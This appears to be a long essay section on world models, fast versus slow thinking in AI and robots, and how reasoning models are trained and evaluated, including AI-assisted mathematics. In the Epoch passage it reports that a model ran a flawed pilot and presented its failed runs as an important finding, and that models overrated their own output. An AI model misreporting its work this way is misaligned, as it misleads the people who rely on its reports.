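In a small experiment from the same article, the researchers gave Google's video generator Veo 3.1 one frame of a robot arm beside a toaster. They asked for a video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The movements were smooth, the background stayed still and the two actions came in the right order. But the arm never pushed the lever fully down and at times seemed to pull it up. Almost at once, its two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. A robot that relied on this video would fail to toast the bread, even though a viewer might find the clip convincing.

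Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Saman Motamed and colleagues published in January 2025, measures how accurately video models predict physical events. They filmed events involving solids, fluids, light, magnetism and heat, showed the models the beginning of each film, and compared the models' continuations with the real footage. A score of 100 means that a continuation matches the footage as closely as a second take of the same event does. The best model scored just under 30. In a separate test of visual realism, a language model had to tell generated clips from real ones. Clips from OpenAI's Sora were the hardest to detect, but Sora had the lowest physics score. Today's video models are much newer, so the scores are out of date, but the two tests still measure different things.

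*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) advertises the new simulator's "advanced physics". Popular AI notes that the launch examples came without a reproducible benchmark comparing predicted motion with measured motion. It suggests simple checks, such as putting an object behind a wall, walking away and coming back to see whether it is still there, or repeating a collision under changed conditions. The second check is close to what a planner needs, because it tests whether the prediction changes correctly when the action does.

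### Whether text and scale are enough

LeCun argues that models trained on text cannot handle continuous, noisy data from the physical world. A language model chooses from a fixed list of word fragments, so it can give each one a probability. No such list exists for the next camera image, which could differ from the last in countless slight ways, most of them irrelevant. Sitzmann agrees that language is the wrong basis for controlling robots. He reports that if researchers simply train the usual language-model architecture to predict pixels, its output soon degenerates into noise.

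Sitzmann's group also found a way around that problem. Their method, Diffusion Forcing, keeps long videos stable by combining next-step prediction with the technique image generators use to turn noise into a picture. Continuous data therefore seems to hinder one training method, but that doesn't prove large networks can't learn from the physical world. Betker's claim was about multimodal models, which learn from images and sound as well as text, so LeCun's argument against text alone doesn't apply to much of it.

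The evidence on whether scale makes world models more reliable is mixed. Hafner thinks researchers already have the basic framework for household robots and mainly lack data, computing power and large-scale deployment. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that larger world models alone will reproduce the richness of human ones, which include causes at several levels and what other people are thinking. In the AdaJEPA experiment on pushing blocks, more training data helped a frozen model, as Betker expected. Learning while acting, which he mentioned only in a side note, helped more.

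In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, Angjoo Kanazawa suggests that a language model could serve as the interface, supplying language and common sense, while a separate world model records where things are and what has happened to them.

### A name for whatever is missing

According to Quanta Magazine, LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential, though they disagree about much else in AI. Mitchell is wary of this agreement. She says in Jiang's article that the term has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack. She expects world models to bring real improvements, but fears the industry will use the label to cover every gap between today's systems and AGI.

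Her criticism applies to Betker's definition as long as "robust" has no threshold. A defender can explain any agent's failure by saying that its world model wasn't robust enough, so no failure could count against the definition. The taxi studies show how to make the definition more specific by stating which predictions the world model must get right, how far from its training, and how often.

Mitchell also includes the ability to know how uncertain one's own predictions are, which accurate prediction doesn't provide. The taxi model kept driving after it had lost track of where it was. A heating robot will sometimes lose track of the heating system's state, and it can avoid flooding the kitchen if it notices in time and goes back to read the gauge.

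## Whether a world model belongs to fast or slow thinking

Betker counts the world model as fast thinking, or System 1. But the agent he describes in *General Intelligence (2024)* plans using System 2, or slow reasoning, "in conjunction with its world model", so slow reasoning also relies on the world model's predictions. Yann LeCun borrows the same two labels from psychology but assigns the world model to System 2. His agent can react quickly without predicting anything.

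### Reacting and planning in LeCun's design

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
- The *world model* fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The *cost* module reduces a state to one number, the agent's discomfort. Part of it is hard-wired, for things like damage or a low battery. The other part, the critic, learns to predict later discomfort.
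- *Short-term memory* holds past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- The *actor* proposes actions and sends them to the motors.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

In Mode-1, which LeCun compares to System 1, perception turns the sensor signals x into a state, s = Enc(x), and a policy inside the actor turns the state into an action, a = A(s). The policy can be sophisticated and may retrieve information from memory. The cost module also records how bad the present state is, and the world model can predict the next state to learn from its error, but neither affects the choice of action.

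Mode-2, the counterpart of System 2, takes seven steps:

1. Perception estimates the present state, and the cost module computes its cost.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the resulting states one after another, each from the last: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states: F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor changes the series to reduce F and returns to step 3, until it has a series with a low cost.
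6. The actor carries out the first action, or the first few, and the process starts again from a new observation.
7. Memory stores the states and costs, which later serve to train the critic.

Control engineers have used this procedure, model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function. AdaJEPA, the block-pushing system from his team, plans in much the same way. Planning takes more computation than Mode-1. A ten-step plan that the actor revises twenty times needs about 200 predictions, whereas Mode-1 needs one pass through the policy.

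An agent can learn to act without planning every time. It first plans in Mode-2 and saves the best actions it finds, ǎ[t], with the states in which it chose them. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce the difference D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])) between the planned action and the policy's own. After enough training, the policy immediately produces a good approximation of the plan. In the slides for *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), LeCun calls this "compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". The policy can also provide a starting point for the next plan, so step 5 finishes sooner.

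LeCun still places the world model in System 2. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he described System 1 as going from state to action without being able to imagine what the action will do. He said that agents based on language models work this way, while those of his company, AMI Labs, plan with a world model. This contrast favors his company, and it is too sharp. Before making a change to a mail server, the language model in the Qwen-AgentWorld study correctly predicted that the change would fail, and reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

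### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Reinforcement learning researchers draw a similar distinction between *model-free* and *model-based* control. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) used it in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* to explain why animals sometimes act out of habit and sometimes towards a goal.

A model-free controller stores one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the long-run reward that follows. It chooses quickly because it only has to compare these numbers, but they don't specify what the reward is. A model-based controller stores what each action leads to next, and it calculates an action's value by following the possible sequences of events. For example, pressing a lever drops food into a trough, and going to the trough lets the agent eat. Following these sequences takes more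 time and resources, which Kool and colleagues (2018), in a chapter of *Goal-Directed Decision Making*, consider inevitable. But it lets an agent pursue a new goal without relearning how the world works.

Psychologists can tell which kind of control an animal is using by making a reward less desirable. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then either let the rats eat their fill of pellets or teach them to associate pellets with illness, and return the rats to the lever. No food arrives during the test, so the rats can't learn anything new about the result of pressing.

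Moderately trained rats press much less, but rats trained extensively on one lever and one food keep pressing because the value they have stored for pressing is still high. Rats that have two actions earning two different foods stay sensitive to the change even after extensive training.

Brain damage can impair one kind of control while sparing the other. If the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, lacks its normal supply of dopamine, a rat learns the task but never forms the habit. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, or to several regions connected with it, has the opposite effect, so that even moderately trained rats keep pressing the lever.

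Daw and colleagues propose that the brain follows whichever controller is more certain. Early in training, the model-based controller is more certain because a single new fact immediately changes its value for every relevant action, while stored values update gradually. After long practice, the stored values become reliable, but the model-based controller's search still makes small errors that accumulate with each step. In their simulation, habit took over the lever press but not the final visit to the trough, where the search is short. This roughly matches what rats do, though the evidence about the trough is more limited. For simplicity, Daw and colleagues treat the two controllers as strictly separate in the simulation.

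This research supports LeCun's placement of the world model. It also suggests a rule for switching between modes, which his design lacks. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator as an unsolved problem.

But a habit of pressing a lever serves only one goal, so it is a poor guide to fast policies in general. Richens and colleagues proved that any policy, however fast it reacts, must contain an accurate predictor if it succeeds at enough long goals.

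### A cup slides off a tray

Suppose the household robot is carrying a cup of tea on a tray to the sofa. It steps on a toy, the tray tilts and the cup begins to slide.

| Moment | Betker's scheme | LeCun's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Before setting off | Slow reasoning and the world model together produce a plan for carrying the tray | Mode-2 simulates several ways of carrying the tray and picks the one with the lowest cost |
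| The cup slides | The world model predicts at once that the cup will fall | The policy levels the tray without a prediction |
| Afterwards | The robot compares the result with its expectation and may update the world model | The world model can learn from the difference between its prediction and the next observation |

The two schemes differ mainly in the middle row. Betker's robot knows immediately that the cup will fall, but in his cycle it can act on a prediction only by making a plan, and the tea would spill before the plan was finished. LeCun's robot can react in time without predicting the fall. It could have learned to level the tray because tilted trays preceded high costs in training, as a rat learns to press a lever.

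Now suppose the family has told the robot that the cup is cracked and will be thrown away, and that a toddler is playing on the floor to the robot's left. To level the tray, the robot has to swing an elbow to the left. A robot that compares outcomes would let the cup fall, while one acting on a stored reaction would save the cup and hit the child. LeCun's configurator could prevent the collision by adjusting the policy in advance, but only if it had been told that the toddler matters.

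People seem to have both abilities. Meta AI notes that babies learn at around nine months that unsupported objects fall. An adult who sees a cup at the edge of a table expects it to fall without working anything out, even on television, where there is nothing to catch. This prediction is quick but involves no reaction, so it fits Betker's description of intuition better than LeCun's Mode-1.

### Whether people have two systems at all

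Both men rely on a distinction that psychologists dispute. Keith Stanovich introduced the names System 1 and System 2 in 1999. As the idea spread, critics complained that it had too many versions and vague definitions. They also said that the many attributes assigned to each system didn't reliably occur together, and that a single process could explain the same data.

Evans and Stanovich (2013) replied in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that these critics were attacking a whole family of theories as if it were a single theory. They defended a narrower distinction between two types of process. A Type 1 process is autonomous: it runs whenever its trigger appears, without higher-level control. It also uses little working memory, the small store of information that a person keeps active while thinking. Type 1 processes tend to be fast, but speed is not part of the definition.

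By this definition, both types of thinking can use the same knowledge. The expectation that the cup will fall comes automatically, so it is Type 1. Comparing five ways to carry a tray up the stairs uses the same knowledge of cups and trays, but it is Type 2 because it takes up working memory.

In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh of Yale argued that psychologists should stop dividing thinking into two types. People usually assign mental processes to a type by whether they are conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. Melnikoff and Bargh said that nobody had shown that these features go together, that there was good reason to think they were unrelated, and that the features themselves were incoherent. For example, a practised driver's trip home is intentional but takes little effort, so it has features of both types.

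Evans, Stanovich and three other psychologists answered that the criticism was out of date. They argued that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides processes into two types, and that no other feature has to correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh responded in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) by citing passages in which four of the five had continued to list the features together. They added that if the defining feature is unrelated to speed, effort, awareness or anything else, the theory can't predict anything.

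That answers the reply well, but not everything Evans and Stanovich have written. They also say that some features are imperfectly correlated, and a theory on which autonomous processes are faster on average does make a prediction. But such a theory can't justify treating "fast" and "System 1" as synonyms, as Betker does.

In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, Wim De Neys, one of the five, has since criticised an assumption shared by many dual-process theories, that some answers come only from intuition and others only from deliberation. If only deliberation could produce the right answer, it is hard to see what would prompt a person to start deliberating. LeCun's configurator faces the same difficulty, because it has to detect that a reaction is inadequate before the world model has simulated the result.

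Another possibility, suggested by the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is that slow thinking is a series of quick Type 1 processes whose results pass through working memory. LeCun's Mode-2 has this structure, although he doesn't describe it that way. Each prediction is one quick pass through the world model, but planning is slow because it needs many passes. Short-term memory holds the results.

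### Fast and slow networks in robots

Robot engineers have adopted the psychologists' labels because their most versatile models are too slow for some tasks. A *vision-language model*, an LLM that also takes images, can interpret a wide range of instructions but is too slow to control a hand, while small policies are quick but of little use beyond their own task. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites RT-2, an early large robot model whose biggest version chose actions one to three times a second. A typical small policy does so about 50 times a second.

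Many designers therefore use one fast network and one slow network. The best-known examples are Figure's *Helix* and NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025). Figure added a third network in Helix 02.

| Network | What it receives | How often it runs | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, System 2 | Camera images, the robot's posture, a command in words | 7–9 times a second | A list of numbers that encodes the intended behaviour |
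| Helix, System 1 | The same images and posture, plus System 2's latest list | 200 times a second | Targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head |
| GR00T N1, System 2 | Camera images, a command in words | 10 times a second | Features that combine the image and the command |
| GR00T N1, System 1 | Those features, plus the robot's posture | 120 actions a second, in batches of 16 | Motor actions |
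| Helix 02, System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, posture, System 2's list | 200 times a second | Targets for every joint in the body |
| Helix 02, System 0 | The state of the joints and the motion of the body | 1,000 times a second | Commands to the motors, including for balance |

A cup that falls one metre hits the floor in about 0.45 seconds. In that time, Helix's fast network issues 90 commands and its slow network updates the intention three or four times. RT-2's largest version would make at most one decision.

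GR00T N1's fast network gets visual information only from the slow network's features. It outputs 120 actions a second, but those features update at most ten times a second. For this reason, Cui and colleagues don't count GR00T N1 as a true dual system. *Libra-VLA* (2026) objects that the features become increasingly out of date as the scene changes. Figure prepares Helix for this kind of delay by including it in training.

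Other designs have two networks that do not run at independent speeds. According to *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the fast network in several of them has to wait for the slow one before it can act.

How fast a "slow" network can run also depends on the computer. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) measured the benefit of running the slow network less often than the fast one. On Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, limiting the slow network to five runs a second made action prediction 1.46 times faster, and a limit of ten made it 1.30 times faster. Without a limit, the slow network could run 19 times a second on Jetson Thor and about 301 times a second on faster hardware.

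A network that finishes in a few milliseconds isn't deliberating in any ordinary sense. By LeCun's definition, both of Helix's networks are System 1, because neither tests possible actions in a world model before choosing one. The slow network interprets the scene and the command, and the fast one carries out the intention. Figure's System 2 also puts behaviours in order, such as going to the dishwasher before opening it, which is closer to planning. But Figure doesn't describe it as simulating alternatives.

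NVIDIA's more recent models show how loosely engineers apply these labels. GR00T N1.6 uses Cosmos Reason, which NVIDIA calls a world model, to break instructions into steps, so here the world model is on the slow side. NVIDIA has chosen DreamZero as the basis for a later model, GR00T N2. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero as a single network that predicts the next stretch of video and the robot's actions together. After the robot acts, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory so that errors don't build up. This makes the world model part of the acting loop, as Betker's account would suggest, but DreamZero predicts one future alongside its actions and doesn't search through several for the best.

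### Taking the slow network away

If the slow network supplies something like reasoning, removing it should hurt the robot's performance more in unfamiliar situations than in routine ones. Figure reports no such test for Helix or Helix 02. The test would be awkward with GR00T N1, because without the slow network, the fast network would lose its view of the scene as well as the instructions.

Figure's comparison for Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes doesn't settle the question either. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Figure kept the same architecture and changed only the earlier training. In one video, the robot fails to pick up an object and tries again from another angle. A slow network may have changed the plan, or a fast one may have reacted to the empty hand.

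Cui and colleagues came closest to the missing test. They had a large-model policy and a small, fast policy, each working alone, grasp objects in a simulator 100 times under each condition. They use the small policy as System 1 in their dual design. Both policies were trained only on stationary objects.

| Movement of the object | Large-model policy alone | Small policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82% |
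| Left | 0% | 84% |
| Forward | 0% | 46% |
| Diagonal | 0% | 67% |
| Circle | 0% | 80% |

The small policy coped with moving objects without any slow network, although it was less reliable than the large one when nothing moved. This may not show that reacting needs speed more than understanding, because Cui and colleagues attribute the large policy's failure mainly to its use of the last six camera frames. The features it extracts from those frames stay steady in training but vary when the object moves, so the policy received inputs unlike any in its training, and a faster computer might not have helped. The commands were also simple, so there was little opportunity for a language model to improve the results.

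Cui and colleagues suspect that the two networks may not need to run at different speeds. If the fast network gains little from the slow network's features, how often it receives them hardly matters.

### What a definition should ask for instead

If LeCun has the mapping right, Betker's definition includes a predictor and a planner but nothing that reacts. A robot could meet all three requirements and still drop cups because it reacts too slowly. This would be a minor fault for many purposes, such as controlling a boiler or using a website, where the agent usually has time to think, but it would matter on a busy road. A definition could require the agent to act within the time its environment allows, or it could omit reactions and expect the agent to learn them by practising its own plans, as LeCun's agent does.

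A more serious problem is that habits would qualify as a world model if the term means whatever gives quick and fairly accurate answers. An overtrained rat is quick, and its pressing was the right choice as long as it wanted the food. A machine with only such habits could look capable until someone changed the objective, and Betker wants an agent that can attempt any objective. The wording of his second requirement allows such a machine, although his own cycle rules it out because the machine has no expectation to compare with the result.

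It would be clearer to define the world model by its ability to predict the consequences of actions, and to treat speed as a separate requirement. To test for a world model, an examiner could borrow from the rat experiments by making a familiar outcome undesirable, giving the agent no further practice, and seeing whether it changes its behaviour straight away. A policy trained on many goals might pass without any search, but it may well contain a world model too.

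The same world model can serve fast and slow thinking. A single prediction is quick enough to count as intuition, and a planner can chain hundreds of them for slower reasoning. Some robot designs combine the two speeds in one network, as FiS-VLA does according to the survey *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025). According to *Libra-VLA*, a drawback is that the shared weights must encode both the meaning of a scene and its fine physical detail. In HyperVLA, another design in the survey, the slow network generates the weights of the fast one, which resembles the role of LeCun's configurator.

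However, sharing one world model means that LeCun's agent can use it for only one complex task at a time, even though it can run many policies at once. A robot that is working out where a boiler leaks while it carries tea has to carry the cup by reflex, without using the world model.

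## Slow reasoning as a separate capacity

The third part of Betker's definition is a mechanism for "deep introspection on arbitrary topics". When he wrote *General Intelligence (2024)*, he thought there was no well-known way to build one. He was confident that existing network designs could do it and expected the work to take two to three years. OpenAI released a reasoning model called o1 in September 2024, three months after he wrote this.

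### Why one pass is not enough

An LLM writes in small fragments called tokens. To choose each one, it passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, so it does the same number of consecutive operations whether the question is easy or hard.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain why this is a problem. They define reasoning as a search. From a question x, the system moves through a series of states,

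s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

and stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition, H(x, sₖ) = 1. Both the next step and the total number of steps depend on what the system has found so far. A robot looking for a leak works this way. It checks the bedroom only after it has ruled out the boiler, and it stops when it finds the wet patch, however many rooms that takes.

A single pass through a model applies a fixed series of operations, so it can't continue until it finds the answer. Writing down intermediate results removes this limit, because each pass can use what the model wrote in earlier ones. In an idealised setting, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of any computation if it can write t tokens before answering. Nwadike and colleagues add that the number of steps should not be fixed in advance, since the model would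 then have to stop searching even if it had found nothing.

Users were already asking models to "think step by step" in 2022. OpenAI's advance with o1 was to train a model to do this well.

### One training step

OpenAI published few details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025, when it released the reasoning model R1. Suppose a training question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. The answer is 401.

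1. The model writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it chooses tokens partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. Say four attempts reach 401, and twelve reach something else, such as 467, which includes the multiples of both.
3. The program scores each attempt against the rest of the group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct attempt scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.
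4. The training procedure changes the weights slightly, so that the model becomes more likely to produce the tokens in the correct attempts and less likely to produce those in the wrong ones.

The program doesn't grade the steps in between. But the model succeeds more often when it checks its work, so checking becomes more common. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, this way without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its attempts grew much longer during training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

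If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so it can learn only from questions that it sometimes gets right.

### One answer

The trained model first writes working that the user may never see. Given the same question, it might count 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, and calculate 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. It might then test the method on the numbers from 1 to 15. The method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, but listing the matching numbers gives only six: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12. The method wrongly included 15, a multiple of both, so the model subtracts the 66 a second time and answers 401.

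Working longer usually helps with this kind of problem. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, its earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

Developers have since taken slow reasoning much further. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on a leading set of benchmarks. It wrote 275 million tokens in total, almost four times the median for competing systems, at an average cost of $26.54 per task. A family could wait 45 minutes for a plan to fix a cold house, but that would be too long if a pipe had burst.

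### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those problems already had solutions. A language model first resolved a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

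In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and a rival team relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

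The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It equals zero at every negative even number, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are infinitely many of these zeros, so nobody can prove the hypothesis by checking them one at a time.

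In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. All 650 ideas from the first round failed. The attempt produced a new result about how many of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann predicted, but the technique it used could not lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

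Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. He wrote it up as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds:

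- The statement of the hypothesis comes from Lean's standard mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The proof has 175,187 modules and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, as Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

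A long search had therefore found the correct answer to a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. This is very strong evidence of slow reasoning in mathematics. But the checks don't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, and Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas. Mathematicians are also still examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

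Betker also wants an agent to stay coherent over long periods. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude spent about eleven days in August translating a proof of the theorem into Lean and left no gaps. The heating repair would take less time, but new leaks could appear while the agent worked, a difficulty that Lean does not present.

### The same network, run for longer

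A reasoning model has no separate reasoning part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was a single model that could answer at once or think first. Making a model think for longer can improve its accuracy a little. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports that stopping a model from finishing and inserting the word "Wait" raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%.

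Extra time is of limited use to a model that hasn't learned to use it. R1-Zero had the same architecture as the model it started from, which could also have written thousands of tokens. In training, R1-Zero learned when to check a result, abandon an approach or stop. Slow reasoning is therefore a separate capacity in the sense that engineers can add it to a network that lacks it and measure the difference. Nothing in Betker's cycle requires a separate part for slow reasoning, though his word "mechanism" may suggest one, and people also use the same brain for quick and careful thought.

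Some of the extra computation may also happen inside the network. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which usually means that a network runs some of its layers more than once before it chooses a token. Nwadike and colleagues doubt that loops can replace written steps, because networks run efficiently on modern chips only if designers cap the internal work for each token, whereas a model can write as many steps as a problem needs.

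### Whether the training adds ability

In April 2025 Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* and answered that it mostly does not. They compared trained models with the *base models* they came from by counting how many problems each solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models were well ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. In one comparison, each model had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME:

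| | Trained model solved it | Trained model never solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solved it | 19 | 4 |
| Base model never solved it | 0 | 7 |

This evidence suggests that training makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find, while it loses the ability to find a few others. This fits how the training step works, since a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails.

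*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) gave this view more support. One model's score on a mathematics test rose by 29.1 points when it trained with correct rewards, and by 21.4 points when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model had already learned. However, random rewards did little to improve models from other families, so the effect may depend on the first model's earlier training.

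Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that Yue and colleagues counted attempts as correct based on the final answer alone. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and usually found at least one sound solution. But when Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if another model also judged its reasoning sound, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed.

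A team at NVIDIA objected that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), the team trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The model then solved some types of problem that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Presumably, it had learned skills from easier problems that it could combine to solve harder ones.

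The distinction between adding ability and drawing it out also matters less as problems get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a chain of 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Training that produces this improvement could be described as only making the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but without it, a chain of 1,000 steps would take more than 10⁴⁵ attempts, far too many for anyone to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by sampling from a base model.

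The dispute matters more for forecasting than for defining AGI. If training only draws out existing ability, progress should stall once it has drawn out all of it. A definition of AGI needs to specify what a system can do, not when in training it learned to do it.

### Subjects without an answer key

The training step needs a stored answer, which is often available in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. But Betker asks for reasoning on "arbitrary topics", and most topics have no such answers.

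Before o1, there was little sign that writing out reasoning steps helped models in most subjects. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) found that the steps improved results mainly in mathematics and logic. On an exam covering dozens of subjects, they made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. It grades each result by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better at clearly defined tasks like coding than at those that needed judgement.

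In one case, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

In November Hong (2026) reported on a further round of tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

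That preference may explain much of the gap. In Nwadike and colleagues' definition, a search ends when a state meets the stopping condition. In Lean, a program checks whether a proof is finished and never accepts an unfinished one. A model designing a chart has to evaluate the chart itself. If it overrates its work, it will stop too early, and extra thinking time won't help.

Checkable results are not enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. The models could measure their progress exactly and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. Each check was a slow, expensive experiment, whereas Lean can reject a bad step almost at once.

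Models already do some open-ended work very well. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a deliberately vague request for something impressive to share with readers, and thought the resulting video was at the level of a human expert. Models' ability also varies across tasks that computers can check. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

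A model may be able to score highly in a familiar subject without reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school arithmetic questions of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next question step by step, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of reasoning because there is no known solution to train on.

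How much of this counts against today's models depends on what Betker means by "arbitrary". He doesn't require success, so on a lenient reading current models already qualify, because they will reason at length about any topic a user names. A stricter definition could require that longer thinking improve results in most subjects. Epoch's studies don't measure that directly, but a model that keeps its first attempt gains little from more time. Longer reasoning can even reduce accuracy, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) reports for simple counting questions with irrelevant details added.

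### Introspection in the strict sense

Betker uses "deep introspection" to mean reasoning. Psychologists and philosophers use "introspection" more narrowly, to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, and a model can reason well without that knowledge.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school. It had apparently learned this explanation from text, separately from the method it had developed through practice.

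Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. When the concept was capital letters, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best on the test, named the right concept about 20% of the time.

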